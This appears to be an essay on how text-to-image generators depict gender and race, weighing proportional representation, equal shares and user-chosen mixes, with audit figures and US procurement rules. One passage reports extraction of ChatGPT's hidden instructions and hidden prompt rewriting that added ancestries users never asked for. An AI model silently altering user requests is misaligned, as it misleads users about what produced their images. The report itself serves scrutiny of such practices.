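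Averaging over a year narrows the margin of error, but it would still be about eight points either way even if twelve monthly surveys of that size each reached different judges. The real margin is wider because the survey interviews many households more than once, so its agreement with Bloomberg's figure for judges is partly luck. Where courts publish their own lists of judges, those are a better baseline.

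Labour statistics also merge jobs that generators may separate. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of "a scientist" with a broad category in which women are 48%, but note that women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. If a generator depicted scientists as people in a physics laboratory and showed 20% women, it would match the figure for physicists but fall 28 points below the one for the broad category. For "babysitter", the closest category they could find was childcare workers, which includes people with quite different jobs.

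The word "judge" is ambiguous, since people also judge dog shows, gymnastics and baking contests. No labour statistic combines these judges with court judges. If a tenth of the pictures showed talent show judges, an auditor would have to discard them or find a separate baseline.

Other prompts have no clear population to match. Surveys ask people how happy they are, but the proportion of women among "happy people" would depend on which answers the survey counted as happy. Nobody keeps a register of "successful people" or "good neighbours". The population for "a person" could be the user's city, the user's country or the whole world, and the racial mix would be very different in each. Crime prompts are harder still, because prison figures cover only people the courts punished. A supporter of proportional representation therefore needs a second rule for prompts like these, and has to defend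 it on grounds other than accuracy.

### Difference or ratio

Even when people agree on the base rate, the size of a gap depends on how they measure it. In Gupta and Brown's audit, women were 8% of real firefighters and between 0% and 6% of the generated ones, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. The table compares the worst of those results with Bloomberg's result for judges.

| | Judges | Firefighters |
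|---|---|---|
| Women in the workforce | 34% | 8% |
| Women in the pictures | 3% | 0% |
| Difference | −31 points | −8 points |
| Women's share in pictures ÷ share in workforce | 0.09 | 0 |
| Men's share in pictures ÷ share in workforce | 1.47 | 1.09 |

Measured by the difference in percentage points, the result for judges is almost four times as bad as the result for firefighters. Measured by the ratio of women's shares, the result for firefighters is worse, because women never appear as firefighters but appear as judges about one-eleventh as often as they should. The ratio of men's shares makes judges the worse case again, even though the pictures are the same. The difference avoids this inconsistency because a 31-point shortfall for women is always a 31-point excess for men.

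Ratios are also imprecise when a group is rare. If none of 100 pictures shows a woman, the 95% Wilson interval for the generator's true share of women runs from 0% to 3.7%. With a base rate of 8%, the ratio could be anything from zero to almost one half. The range for Bloomberg's judges is narrower, about 0.05 to 0.16, because there are more pictures and the base rate is higher.

The difference can never show a large shortfall for a small group. Women can fall at most 8 points short among firefighters, even if no image shows one, so their absence barely changes an average over many jobs. The difference is still the right measure for the argument that pictures inform, because it shows how far off a viewer's estimate would be. The ratio, or a check of whether women's share is close to zero, is better for someone whose main concern is that girls never see a woman in a fire helmet.

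### Does matching freeze past exclusion?

Critics of proportional representation object that the workforce is itself a product of discrimination. Women are about a third of US judges partly because the profession excluded them for so long, and if a generator copies that share, the next generation will learn from its images that judges are mostly men.

Chasalow and Levy describe a historical example of this reasoning, which the historian Dan Bouk named "fatalizing". In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. They cited the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. Those rates were unsurprising so soon after slavery, but the insurers argued that the difference would always exist. From 1884 on, activists persuaded several northern states to pass laws against the practice.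 Even accurate mortality figures could be a bad basis for deciding how to treat people.

The objection is weaker for the generator that Bloomberg tested. Matching the workforce would have raised women's share of the judges it depicted from 3% to 34%, about two-thirds of the way to an even split. Even a critic who wants 50% should regard that as a large improvement.

A rule tied to current figures can also change as the workforce changes. The insurers went wrong partly by treating figures from one moment as permanent, whereas a generator that followed the NAWJ's counts would have shown more women in 2017 than in 2012. A developer would have to update the target every few years, because a trained model doesn't update itself.

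The reply is much weaker for jobs where women are rare or generators already show too many of them. Matching would keep women at 8% of firefighters. The three older versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested showed more women among pilots than the profession has, so matching would have reduced their number. Anyone who defends matching as accurate has to count that reduction as a correction.

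## The case for equal shares

Aiming for women to make up half of the pictured judges avoids having to choose between the American and European judiciaries as a baseline. Supporters argue that a request for "a photo of a judge" leaves the person's gender open, so a generator should show men and women equally often. They can add that today's workforce is a poor guide because it still reflects whom the professions used to exclude. Equal shares can also be used where no base rate exists. Nizam and Davis found that for a smiling person, the Stable Diffusion variant they tested gave over 80% of the faces one of the two lightest skin types. Because there was no base rate to match, they aimed for equal shares of all six Fitzpatrick types.

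For judges, equal shares can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. Women make up 30% to 72% of judges on the American and European courts compared earlier. A generator that always showed 50% women would be off by at most 22 points, while one that always showed the US figure of 34% could be off by 38. A company that doesn't know where its users live might sensibly choose 50%. The argument doesn't extend to firefighters, because 50% is 42 points above women's share of that job in the US.

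The case for exactly half rests mostly on neutrality. Past exclusion is a reason to distrust the 34% as a baseline, but it doesn't justify 50%, because nobody knows how many judges would be women if the profession had never shut them out. In Europe, where women are 60% of judges, equal shares would mean showing a smaller share of women than the courts employ.

### Who defends it

Researchers use equal shares as a standard far more often than they argue for it. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured how evenly the images represented different groups. Smith and colleagues complain that automated audits use this standard "without a well-justified target".

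Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, come closest to justifying equal shares. They summarise fairness as "the absence of any tendency in favor of a person" because of some attribute, and they count an occupation as fair if women make up 46% to 54% of its images. They also call fairness inherently subjective. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion towards equal shares by gender and race, partly because skewed images could "restrict opportunities for minority groups". But they write that "absolute equality might not always be the ideal outcome", and for age they aimed for 75% young and 25% old.

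Other researchers take no position and let the user set the target. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) mentions an even split only as an example, and Nizam and Davis regard every target as a value judgment.

Hammad and Sowah measure skew from 50:50 but leave open whether that or the real workforce is the right ratio. They concluded that current models are highly unlikely to achieve an even ratio because each generator's calculated chance of producing exactly 25 women in 50 images was below 10%. But a generator with perfectly even odds would do so only 11% of the time. Equal shares therefore has to mean equal odds, with some tolerance for chance in any finite set of images. Jin and colleagues likewise allow a small difference between groups.

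### Balance within each prompt

With K groups, the target is

P(group | prompt) = 1/K

for every group and every underspecified prompt. To measure how far a generator misses it, Shen and colleagues average the gaps between all pairs of groups:

bias(prompt) = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ |f_i − f_j|

Here f_i is group i's share of the images, and the sum counts each pair of groups once. Equal shares score 0. Bloomberg's images of judges, 3% of which showed women, would score |0.03 − 0.97| = 0.94. The worst possible score is 2/K, which is 1 for two genders but only 0.5 for four racial groups, so scores for gender and race aren't directly comparable. Before the extra training, Stable Diffusion averaged 0.67 for gender, which is 67% of the maximum, and 0.42 for race, which is 84% of the maximum.

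A weaker version of equal shares requires balance only over all prompts together. A generator that drew only male judges and only female nurses, in equal numbers, would meet this standard but get the worst possible score on both prompts. Runway's Gen-4 came close to this pattern, with a near-even total but strongly stereotyped professions.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with age. On average, about 20% of the people in the original Stable Diffusion's images were older, not far from the 25% target, but every senator was old. After training, the average was 25%, and the standard deviation across occupations had fallen from 26 percentage points to 9.

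The formal definition in *Fair Diffusion* differs from both versions. Friedrich and colleagues require that

P(firefighter | woman) = P(firefighter | man)

and likewise for other occupations, which means that gender and occupation must be unrelated across the images. A generator that showed 20% women in every occupation would satisfy this, even though men would outnumber women four to one. To reach 50% in each occupation, one also needs an even split overall, and Friedrich and colleagues add that by giving each gender the same probability.

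Supporters of equal shares should want balance within each prompt, because their argument applies to each prompt separately. The prompt "a judge" does not specify a gender, regardless of how the generator depicts nurses.

### Which groups get an equal share

The size of an equal share depends on how one divides people into categories. Shen and colleagues started from the race categories of the FairFace dataset, of which they list seven, so each equal share would be 14.3%. Merging East Asian and Southeast Asian people into one category leaves six shares of 16.7%, which raises the target for Black people even though their category is the same.

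Shen and colleagues used four categories because their classifiers could not reliably distinguish some of the original groups. The table compares the targets.

| Target share | Seven categories | Six categories | Four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Middle Eastern and Latino people together | 42.9% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| East and Southeast Asian people together | 28.6% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Black people | 14.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
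| Indian people | 14.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

With four categories, a set of images could pass with no Middle Eastern or Latino faces, as long as a quarter of the people were white. The target share for each group therefore depended on the limits of a face classifier.

Nizam and Davis use GPT-4o, a language model, to list the groups for each occupation. In their example for doctors, it listed white, Asian, Black and "other", so an equal split would give each group a quarter. The target therefore depends on which groups the model lists.

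Gender seems simpler mainly because researchers rarely consider more than two categories. Only six of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed considered more. A third category with an equal share would reduce women's target from 50% to 33.3%, almost exactly women's share of US judges. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their definition needs attributes to be "known, definable, measurable, and separable", requirements that gender identity in a picture does not meet.

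A broad grouping and a finer one can both have equal shares only if every broad group contains the same number of finer groups. Racial categories usually don't meet this condition, but skin-tone classes can. When Nizam and Davis merge the six Fitzpatrick types into three pairs, each pair gets a third, which is twice the 16.7% share of a single type.

The same problem arises in philosophy with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Those probabilities change with how one lists the possibilities. A supporter of equal shares can reply that the groups that matter are those with a history of exclusion. That is a reasonable way to choose them, but it makes the view depend on a judgment about history, so the view is less neutral than it first seemed.

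### A proof about blurred faces

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, prove that a similar conflict arises in a different task, which is reconstructing a sharp face from a blurred photo. A program called PULSE had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white man. Here a real person stands behind each image, so one can ask how often the program gets that person's group right. The form of demographic parity that they study requires the same success rate for every group:

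Pr(x̂ ∈ c | x* ∈ c) is equal for all groups c

where x* is the real face and x̂ the reconstruction. They prove that no program can achieve this both for white and Asian people and for white, South Asian and East Asian people, unless it never confuses the two Asian groups with each other.

Suppose a program correctly classifies 80% of white faces, 80% of South Asian faces and 80% of East Asian faces, and half of its errors on Asian faces confuse the two Asian groups. If both groups are counted as Asian, those errors disappear. The success rate for Asian faces rises to 90%, while the rate for white faces stays at 80%.

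The conflict remains even if the program knows both groupings in advance. Knowing the groups helps only when someone chooses a single grouping. Jalal and colleagues prove that for any one division of people into groups, some reweighting of those groups gives equal success rates. A program that had to satisfy every possible grouping would need to reconstruct every face perfectly.

A proportional standard works without a list of groups. For any blurred image, each group must appear in the reconstructions as often as it does among the real people whose photos would blur to that image. Jalal and colleagues prove that the only method that meets this standard for every grouping is to pick at random among the possible faces, weighting each by how likely it is.

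The method makes errors on minorities at a higher rate. In a test with 125 cats and 500 dogs, it turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats at the highest of four resolutions. The counts are similar, but the error rate was 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. Jalal and colleagues concede that their standard conflicts with the idea that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention, and that acting on this idea would require naming the groups.

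The theorem about success rates doesn't apply directly to "a photo of a judge", because there is no real face to reproduce incorrectly. But the conflict between groupings still arises. If white and Asian people get equal shares, half of the pictures show Asians. Splitting Asians into South Asian and East Asian groups, with equal shares for all three groups, raises that to two-thirds.

Proportional representation has an advantage over equal shares, but only if people can agree on which population to use. A generator that drew at random from a real population of judges would match that population however one divided it, whereas a developer who wants equal shares has to list the groups first.

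### Inmates, soldiers and small minorities

Equal shares would make women half of the prisoners pictured for "inmate", compared with 5.6% of those in German jails. Nizam and Davis use equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record" because arrest data reflect policing patterns, but they do so only for skin tone. Biased policing is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between men and women, so their reason would not justify making half of the suspects women. A supporter of equal shares could still accept that result on the grounds that an illustration isn't a statistic. That argument works only if viewers don't learn from such pictures, in which case the complaint about judges is weaker too.

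Historical prompts cause a different problem. Wan and colleagues warn that applying equal shares everywhere can produce inaccurate and offensive images, citing Google's Gemini, which drew Black men as Nazis. Supporters can reply that the period and the army in "a German soldier in 1943" largely settle who could appear, so the prompt is not underspecified.

That is a good reply, but it uses facts about a population to fill in what the prompt leaves out, so supporters have to say which facts count. If only facts that rule a group out completely count, a generator should show no women among US federal judges with life tenure in 1925, when there were none, but make women half of those in 1935, when there were hardly any. If facts that make a group rare also count, base rates matter again, and it is hard to see why women's 34% share of today's judges should be irrelevant.

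Equal shares would make small minorities appear far more often than they do in the population. Shen and colleagues used "senator" as a test prompt, and their target would make a quarter of the senators Indian, although people of Indian descent are less than 2% of the US population. Any further category would get the same share as the others, however few people belonged to it. Supporters may say that visibility matters most for people whom viewers seldom see. This is a reason to show small groups more often than their share of the population, but not a reason to give every group the same share.

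### Limiting the rule to some roles

Supporters could avoid the worst of these cases by limiting equal shares to occupations, since many people aspire to be judges but not inmates. Hammad and Sowah make a similar argument, writing that stereotyped pictures of jobs "can limit our perception of who can succeed in those fields".

This argument is better than the one from neutrality, but different from it. Neutrality can't explain why the rule should cover "a judge" but not "an inmate", since both prompts leave gender open. Limiting the rule this way depends on a belief in equal opportunity and on the factual claim that pictures influence people's ambitions.

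Limiting the rule to high-status jobs changes it further. Applied to all jobs, equal shares raise a group's share in some and lower it in others. When Nizam and Davis aimed for equal shares, the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30% of the faces in high-status jobs, and the darkest type fell from 34% to 18% in low-status ones. Someone who wants the change only in high-status jobs wants to correct a disadvantage, which is no reason to stop at half. DALL·E 3 showed women as 78% of CEOs, which might correct that disadvantage better than an even split, although it is 28 points above an equal share.

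A supporter of 50% for high-status roles only has to combine the two ideas, using disadvantage to choose the roles and neutrality to set the share. The combination is coherent, but it needs a list of high-status roles, which people can dispute as much as any base rate. Nizam and Davis checked their list against a published scale of occupational prestige, yet they class security guards, who score 48.1, as low-status and postal workers, who score 45.3, as moderate. Judges score 77 on a scale that ends at 78, so any sensible cut-off would count them as high-status.

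## The case against a mix chosen by the developer

Proportional representation and equal shares both require someone, in practice the company that runs the generator, to pick a number and apply it to every user. Opponents of demographic steering want the company to leave the mix alone. Others accept that someone has to choose but want the choice to depend on the user or the user's location.

### Changes the user can't see

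One complaint about steering is that it misleads users. When someone types "a judge" and the system silently adds "South Asian woman", the user assumes the picture was generated from "a judge" alone. *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), collects reports of this kind. One developer asked DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

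The same article describes instructions that Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions told the language model to give every person a gender and an ancestry, and to assign the ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Users were therefore getting a version of equal shares without being told. A month later, the rule was no longer in the instructions.

Hidden prompt rewriting can also spoil a precise request. In an experiment that Popular AI cites, 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures, and automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. This is evidence against hidden rewriting in general, but the experiment didn't isolate changes to race or gender, and "a judge" is not a precise request.

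Telling users about the changes would meet most of these complaints, but it would not satisfy someone whose objection is political. A company that openly makes 50% of the judges women has still put its own idea of a fair society into everyone's pictures.

### What the US government's rules require

In July 2025, President Donald Trump made the political objection part of federal purchasing policy. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a destructive ideology and includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in its definition of DEI in AI. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, evidently a reference to Google's Gemini.

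Those passages explain the order's purpose, but its binding part is narrower. Federal agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when a user wants factual information. "Ideological neutrality" requires developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the output, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. The order defines an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses, so it doesn't directly cover a stand-alone image generator, despite the example. It binds companies only through their federal contracts, so it doesn't regulate what they sell to anyone else.

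The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), repeats the two principles but omits the order's words "such as DEI" and never mentions race or sex. Agencies must request basic documents from vendors, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and may also ask about system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), content filters and tests for bias. When deciding which documents to request for image tools, agencies have to use the guidance only "where practicable".

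Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the guidance lapses on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

By late 2026, agencies were applying the policy in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, had drafted a contract clause on "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies criticised the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on October 19, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead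 make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and the government may test it for "unsolicited ideological content".

The clause applies to products in which an LLM is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A formal rulemaking is still to come. The Pentagon stayed closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates for enforcing the principles.

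None of the published principles sets a correct share of women among judges. A generator that shows 3% would probably pass the neutrality test, because nobody intended the skew. A secret instruction to show 50% would probably fail, but a published one might pass, since the White House order lets vendors comply by disclosing their system prompt. An official who took the passage on "manipulation" seriously could still object to the published instruction.

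The truth-seeking principle can also support a mix chosen by the developer. If an official asks a chatbot to show ten typical US judges, that is arguably a request for facts. A system whose images of judges show women 3% of the time would return ten men about three times in four (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), so adding women would make the answer more accurate. Accuracy and non-interference lead to the same pictures of the Founding Fathers but conflict for judges, and the order has no rule for deciding between them.

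### Is there an untouched default?

A common objection to leaving the mix alone is that the existing mix isn't natural, because people's choices helped to produce it. If the people who assembled Stable Diffusion's training images had filtered the web by different rules, they would have ended up with different pictures of judges.

Later tuning changes the mix again, even when it is done for another reason. Realistic Vision is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that a hobbyist tuned for photorealism. Nizam and Davis measured how far the skin tones in each model's images were from an even split between light, medium and dark. For high-status jobs, Realistic Vision scored 0.179, about three times the original model's 0.056. Someone who wants the "untouched" mix would therefore have to choose between the two models.

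Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, go further and argue that every picture imposes standards on its subject. They doubt that accuracy always determines how someone should be depicted, even a historical figure, citing the musical *Hamilton*, which won acclaim with people of colour playing the Founding Fathers. But a theatre audience knows that the casting departs from history, and a user who asks for a historical picture may not realise that the image does too.

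The best reply is that although every model has a skew, a developer can cause a mix without aiming for it. A library that buys books by price will end up with some percentage of women authors without having set a quota. Similarly, a developer can follow the rule "add nothing about race or sex to a request" whatever the training data contains. The rule is clear, outsiders can check it if they can see the rewritten prompts, and it keeps the company out of disputes about the ideal mix of judges. The executive order makes the same distinction with the word "intentionally".

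This works as a defence of a procedure, but it doesn't make the resulting pictures neutral. It also gets weaker once the company has read the audits, because keeping a known skew is a decision too. Supporters of the rule should admit that it forbids raising the share of women among pictured judges from 3% to 34%, even though that would bring the pictures closer to the US judiciary. Anyone whose main objection to steering is that it falsifies the world should welcome that change.

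### Letting the user declare the mix

Nizam and Davis built a system in which the user first chooses the mix, which can be equal shares, US or global statistics, or a distribution of their own. This target, q, gives each group i a share qᵢ.

If the user wants statistics, the language model GPT-4o looks them up and returns the groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. In the paper's example for doctors, it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "other", with a confidence of 0.82. For a prompt such as "a happy person", which has no population figures, it must return a confidence of zero. The system then uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, unless the user has specified otherwise.

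Next, the system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the N requested images among them:

Nᵢ = round(qᵢN)

If the rounded numbers don't add up to N, it adjusts them by one image. After generation, it compares the observed shares pᵢ with the target:

alignment error = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Suppose a user asks for ten images of a judge, with a target of 34% women. Women are due 3.4 images and men 6.6, so the system requests three women and seven men. If the generator obeys every prompt, the error is

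(0.30 − 0.34)² + (0.70 − 0.66)² = 0.0032

and no set of ten images can do better.

| Women among ten judges | Alignment error for a 34% target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2312 |
| 1 | 0.1152 |
| 2 | 0.0392 |
| 3 | 0.0032 |
| 4 | 0.0072 |
| 5 | 0.0512 |

Deciding in advance how many images will show women is more exact than relying on a well-balanced generator. If each picture had an independent 34% chance of showing a woman, the average error for ten pictures would be 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 10 ≈ 0.045, which is 14 times the error when the number is set in advance.

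The advantage disappears when someone wants a single picture. A 34% share of one image rounds to zero women, so a user who asks for one judge at a time will get a man every time. The system could avoid this by choosing a woman at random 34% of the time, or by keeping count across requests. Either would correct the long-run share, but a picture of one judge can't show a mix, so a user who needs only one picture would do better to specify the gender.

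### How well the system hit its targets

Nizam and Davis tested four generators on 30 jobs, including judge. For each job, they made 50 images from the plain prompt and 50 aiming for equal shares. They measured only skin tone and illustrated the effect on gender with a few sample pictures, so the 34% example above applies their method in a way they did not test. The table gives their scores for unevenness across light, medium and dark skin, where zero is a perfectly even split.

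| Generator | High-status jobs, before | High-status jobs, after | All jobs, before | All jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 0.313 | 0.012 | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.179 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The average score fell by between 69% and 91%. The 0.179 figure can't be a plain sum of squares, because the paper reports at least 69% light skin and under 2% dark skin for those jobs, which would give at least 0.227. The table probably uses a variance, which would change the absolute scores but not the relative improvements.

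Declaring a target and then counting the results can help a developer avoid replacing one large skew with another. When EntiGen, an older method that also adds demographic words to prompts, was used on Realistic Vision, 78% of the people shown in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs were dark-skinned, compared with 33% in an even split. Nizam and Davis explain that words for dark skin affect the generator strongly, while words for light skin hardly affect it.

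Nizam and Davis's system also allows targets between the two main views. One setting averages a group's share in the statistics with an equal share, which for women judges would give (34 + 50) / 2 = 42%. They use this setting to test how finely they can control the output, and don't recommend it as a compromise. They decline to call any target correct. They want to make the choice visible so that people can dispute it and check whether the pictures match it.

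The researchers acknowledge that the same openness makes misuse easy. In a stress test with a target of 80% Black people in high-status jobs, 43 of 50 images showed people with the darkest skin type. A user could instead ask for all judges to be white.

### Who sets the default?

A system that lets users choose the mix still needs a default, and people often leave default settings unchanged. In their experiments, Nizam and Davis used global statistics where these existed and equal shares elsewhere. A company that did the same would be choosing the mix for everyone who kept the default, which may be nearly all its users.

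The settings can also be hard to use. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) describes an earlier tool for editing the demographic mix of a set of images. In one example, a user who wants pictures of children sees five boys and selects equal proportions. One of the children turns into an older woman, because the setting also balances age. The user has to fix the age separately to get children again.

A company could instead ask the user whenever a prompt leaves something important open. Shaw and colleagues tested this idea with 29 people, who each made a collage about a subject such as "a Syrian refugee" using four interfaces. One interface secretly rewrote prompts to diversify the people in the images, following instructions said to have leaked from DALL·E. Participants felt less in control with it than with a plain generator, and some rejected its images as inaccurate. One said images of the Chinese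 Communist Revolution looked like modern people in the wrong period.

Another interface used Wikipedia to offer several competing interpretations, each with a reason, and let the participant pick one. When participants ranked the interfaces on control, 86% put this one above the secret rewriting. But 92% also preferred an interface that only suggested more detailed prompts to the secret rewriting, so having a choice probably mattered more than learning about the controversy. The participants came from university departments and student groups, and the topics were identity, history and politics. Someone who just needs a picture of a judge for a slide may be less willing to choose between interpretations.

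Setting the default mix by location would spare users from being asked which mix they want. It would also reproduce the exclusion of women in places like Kuwait, where all judges were men in 2019. Users could override the setting, but again only if they found it. Location is also a poor guide to what someone wants, since a student in Kuwait may be preparing a talk on French courts. The company would still have to decide whether to show a user in Wisconsin the state's mix of judges or the country's.

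### What users say they want

For *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) surveyed 719 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants estimated the share of men or women in six categories: CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. Nine unrelated questions, on topics such as depression, disguised the survey's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images for one category and chose the most appropriate gender mix. Each image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten across the images.

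In all six categories, the average choice was clearly different from 50:50 and leaned towards the mix that people believed to be real. In three of them, the chosen mix didn't differ significantly from the believed one. The pattern held for men and women, for flattering and unflattering roles, and for people with different scores on a sexism scale. This counts against equal shares as a default for American users. It also weakens the suspicion that people want realism for thieves but equality for CEOs.

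The survey supports opponents of steering less than they might hope. Participants chose what they took to be the real mix, and had no option to accept whatever the training data produced. Nobody asked them who should set the mix, so a company that steered its pictures towards labour statistics might please most of them. Richter and colleagues also point out that preferences don't settle what is ethically right. And people can be wrong about the real mix. If they underestimate the share of judges who are women, a generator built to match their expectations would confirm the mistake.

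## Does the model exaggerate its training images or copy them?

If a generator exaggerates the skew in its training images, leaving it alone can't be defended on the grounds that it only reflects the pictures people have published and that any fault lies with the web. Exaggeration also matters to anyone who wants the output to match the workforce, because the generator would miss that target even if its training images matched the workforce exactly. A generator that copies its training images could reach the target with better ones.

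Testing this requires access to the training images, so the best evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Sixty-two occupations

Seshadri and colleagues tested versions 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations, which included lawyer but not judge. They wrote four prompts for each occupation, asking for a photo of the person's face, a portrait, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. They generated 500 images per prompt, or 124,000 for each version. For comparison, they searched the captions of the LAION training collection for each occupation and took 500 of the matching images at random. They used CLIP to label the gender of the people in both sets.

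They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive result means that the output is further from an even split than the training images are. For their example of engineers (25% women in the training images, 10% in the output), A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts, the average for version 1.4 was 12.57 points.

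Women made up 10% of the engineers in the model's output, the same share as in the training images whose captions, like the test prompts, don't mention gender. Where the caption included a gender word or a gendered name, as in "female engineer", 40% of the pictured engineers were women. The 25% figure combines both groups, so comparing the output with it makes the model seem to exaggerate a great deal.

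The two groups differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. About 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women were 17.6% of all the mechanics in the training images. Dropping the captions that indicate gender would leave 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so women's share would be

(0.176 × 0.32) / (0.176 × 0.32 + 0.824 × 0.70) ≈ 9%

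or about half of what it was. A model that copied these remaining images perfectly would appear to exaggerate if an auditor compared it with the full set.

Captions differ from prompts in other ways. A caption that mentions a president may be about the head of a company or a basketball team, while Stable Diffusion usually depicts a national leader when prompted with "president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was most similar to the prompt. The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, for each choice of training images.

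| Training images used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender information | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two-thirds of the apparent exaggeration disappears. As a further check, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts. The average exaggeration fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that didn't indicate gender.

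### What the averages leave out

The remaining 4.35 points depend heavily on the prompt. The average was 1.11 points for photos of a face, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 8.72 for portrait photos. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the difference. In their published percentages for version 1.4, averaged over the 62 occupations, women were about 45% of the people in both the training images and the face photos, but only 29% in the portrait photos. The word "portrait" therefore seems to shift the output towards men in general, rather than exaggerate each job's existing skew.

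The averages also exclude every case in which the majority changed from one gender to the other. Five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor) reversed for all four prompts in both versions, and others reversed for some prompts. With the full set of captions as the baseline, 14 of the 62 occupations reversed for the face prompt in version 1.4, eight towards women and six towards men. Surgeons changed the most, from 30% women in the training images to 82.5% in the generated ones. Under the formula, this would count as 12.7 points of amplification, even though the majority had changed from male to female. Excluding such cases from the average made sense, but they are evidence against simple copying.

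The engineer example also simplifies the full results. In the detailed tables, women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training images. Their share of the output was 10.6% for one prompt in version 1.5 and between 0% and 2.6% for the other seven combinations of prompt and version. If women are 10% of the engineers whose captions don't indicate gender, the model still exaggerated the imbalance for most of the prompts.

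The comparison depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Among lawyers, the closest occupation to judges in the study, women made up 27.6% of the training images. In version 1.4's output, their share was 8% for portraits, 26.5% for faces, 39% for smiling lawyers and 47.7% for lawyers at work. Depending on the prompt, an auditor could have reported that the model exaggerated the skew, copied it or reduced it. The study did not cover judges, so it can't show how much of Bloomberg's 3% came from the training images.

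### Two meanings of copying

Matching the captions to the prompts is the right way to test whether training went wrong. If most training images whose captions say "engineer" without mentioning gender show men, a model that responds to "engineer" with men has learned the captions correctly. But the comparison with all the captions is the right one for someone who wants a generator to mirror the engineers pictured on the web, who would expect 25% women and get 10%. People leave gender out of captions more often when it is the expected one, so a model can copy its training data faithfully and still not reflect published pictures.

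Other researchers have often skipped this distinction. Smith and colleagues cite the fall from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, but they don't make the matched comparison, in which the amplification disappears. They also write that a generator's core network often exaggerates skews in its training data. In an earlier comparison of LAION and Stable Diffusion, Friedrich and colleagues found no clear tendency to amplify skews in specific occupations. For designers, the output was less skewed than the training images.

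A much larger study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, compared the share of women in the training images with their share in Stable Diffusion's images, across thousands of words for kinds of people. A straight line fitted to the results explained about 64% of the variation, which is good evidence that the training images largely determine which words produce men and which produce women. The fit doesn't show whether the model exaggerates, because a model that doubled every skew would also fit a straight line perfectly. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the images showed people who were not white.

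### Guidance

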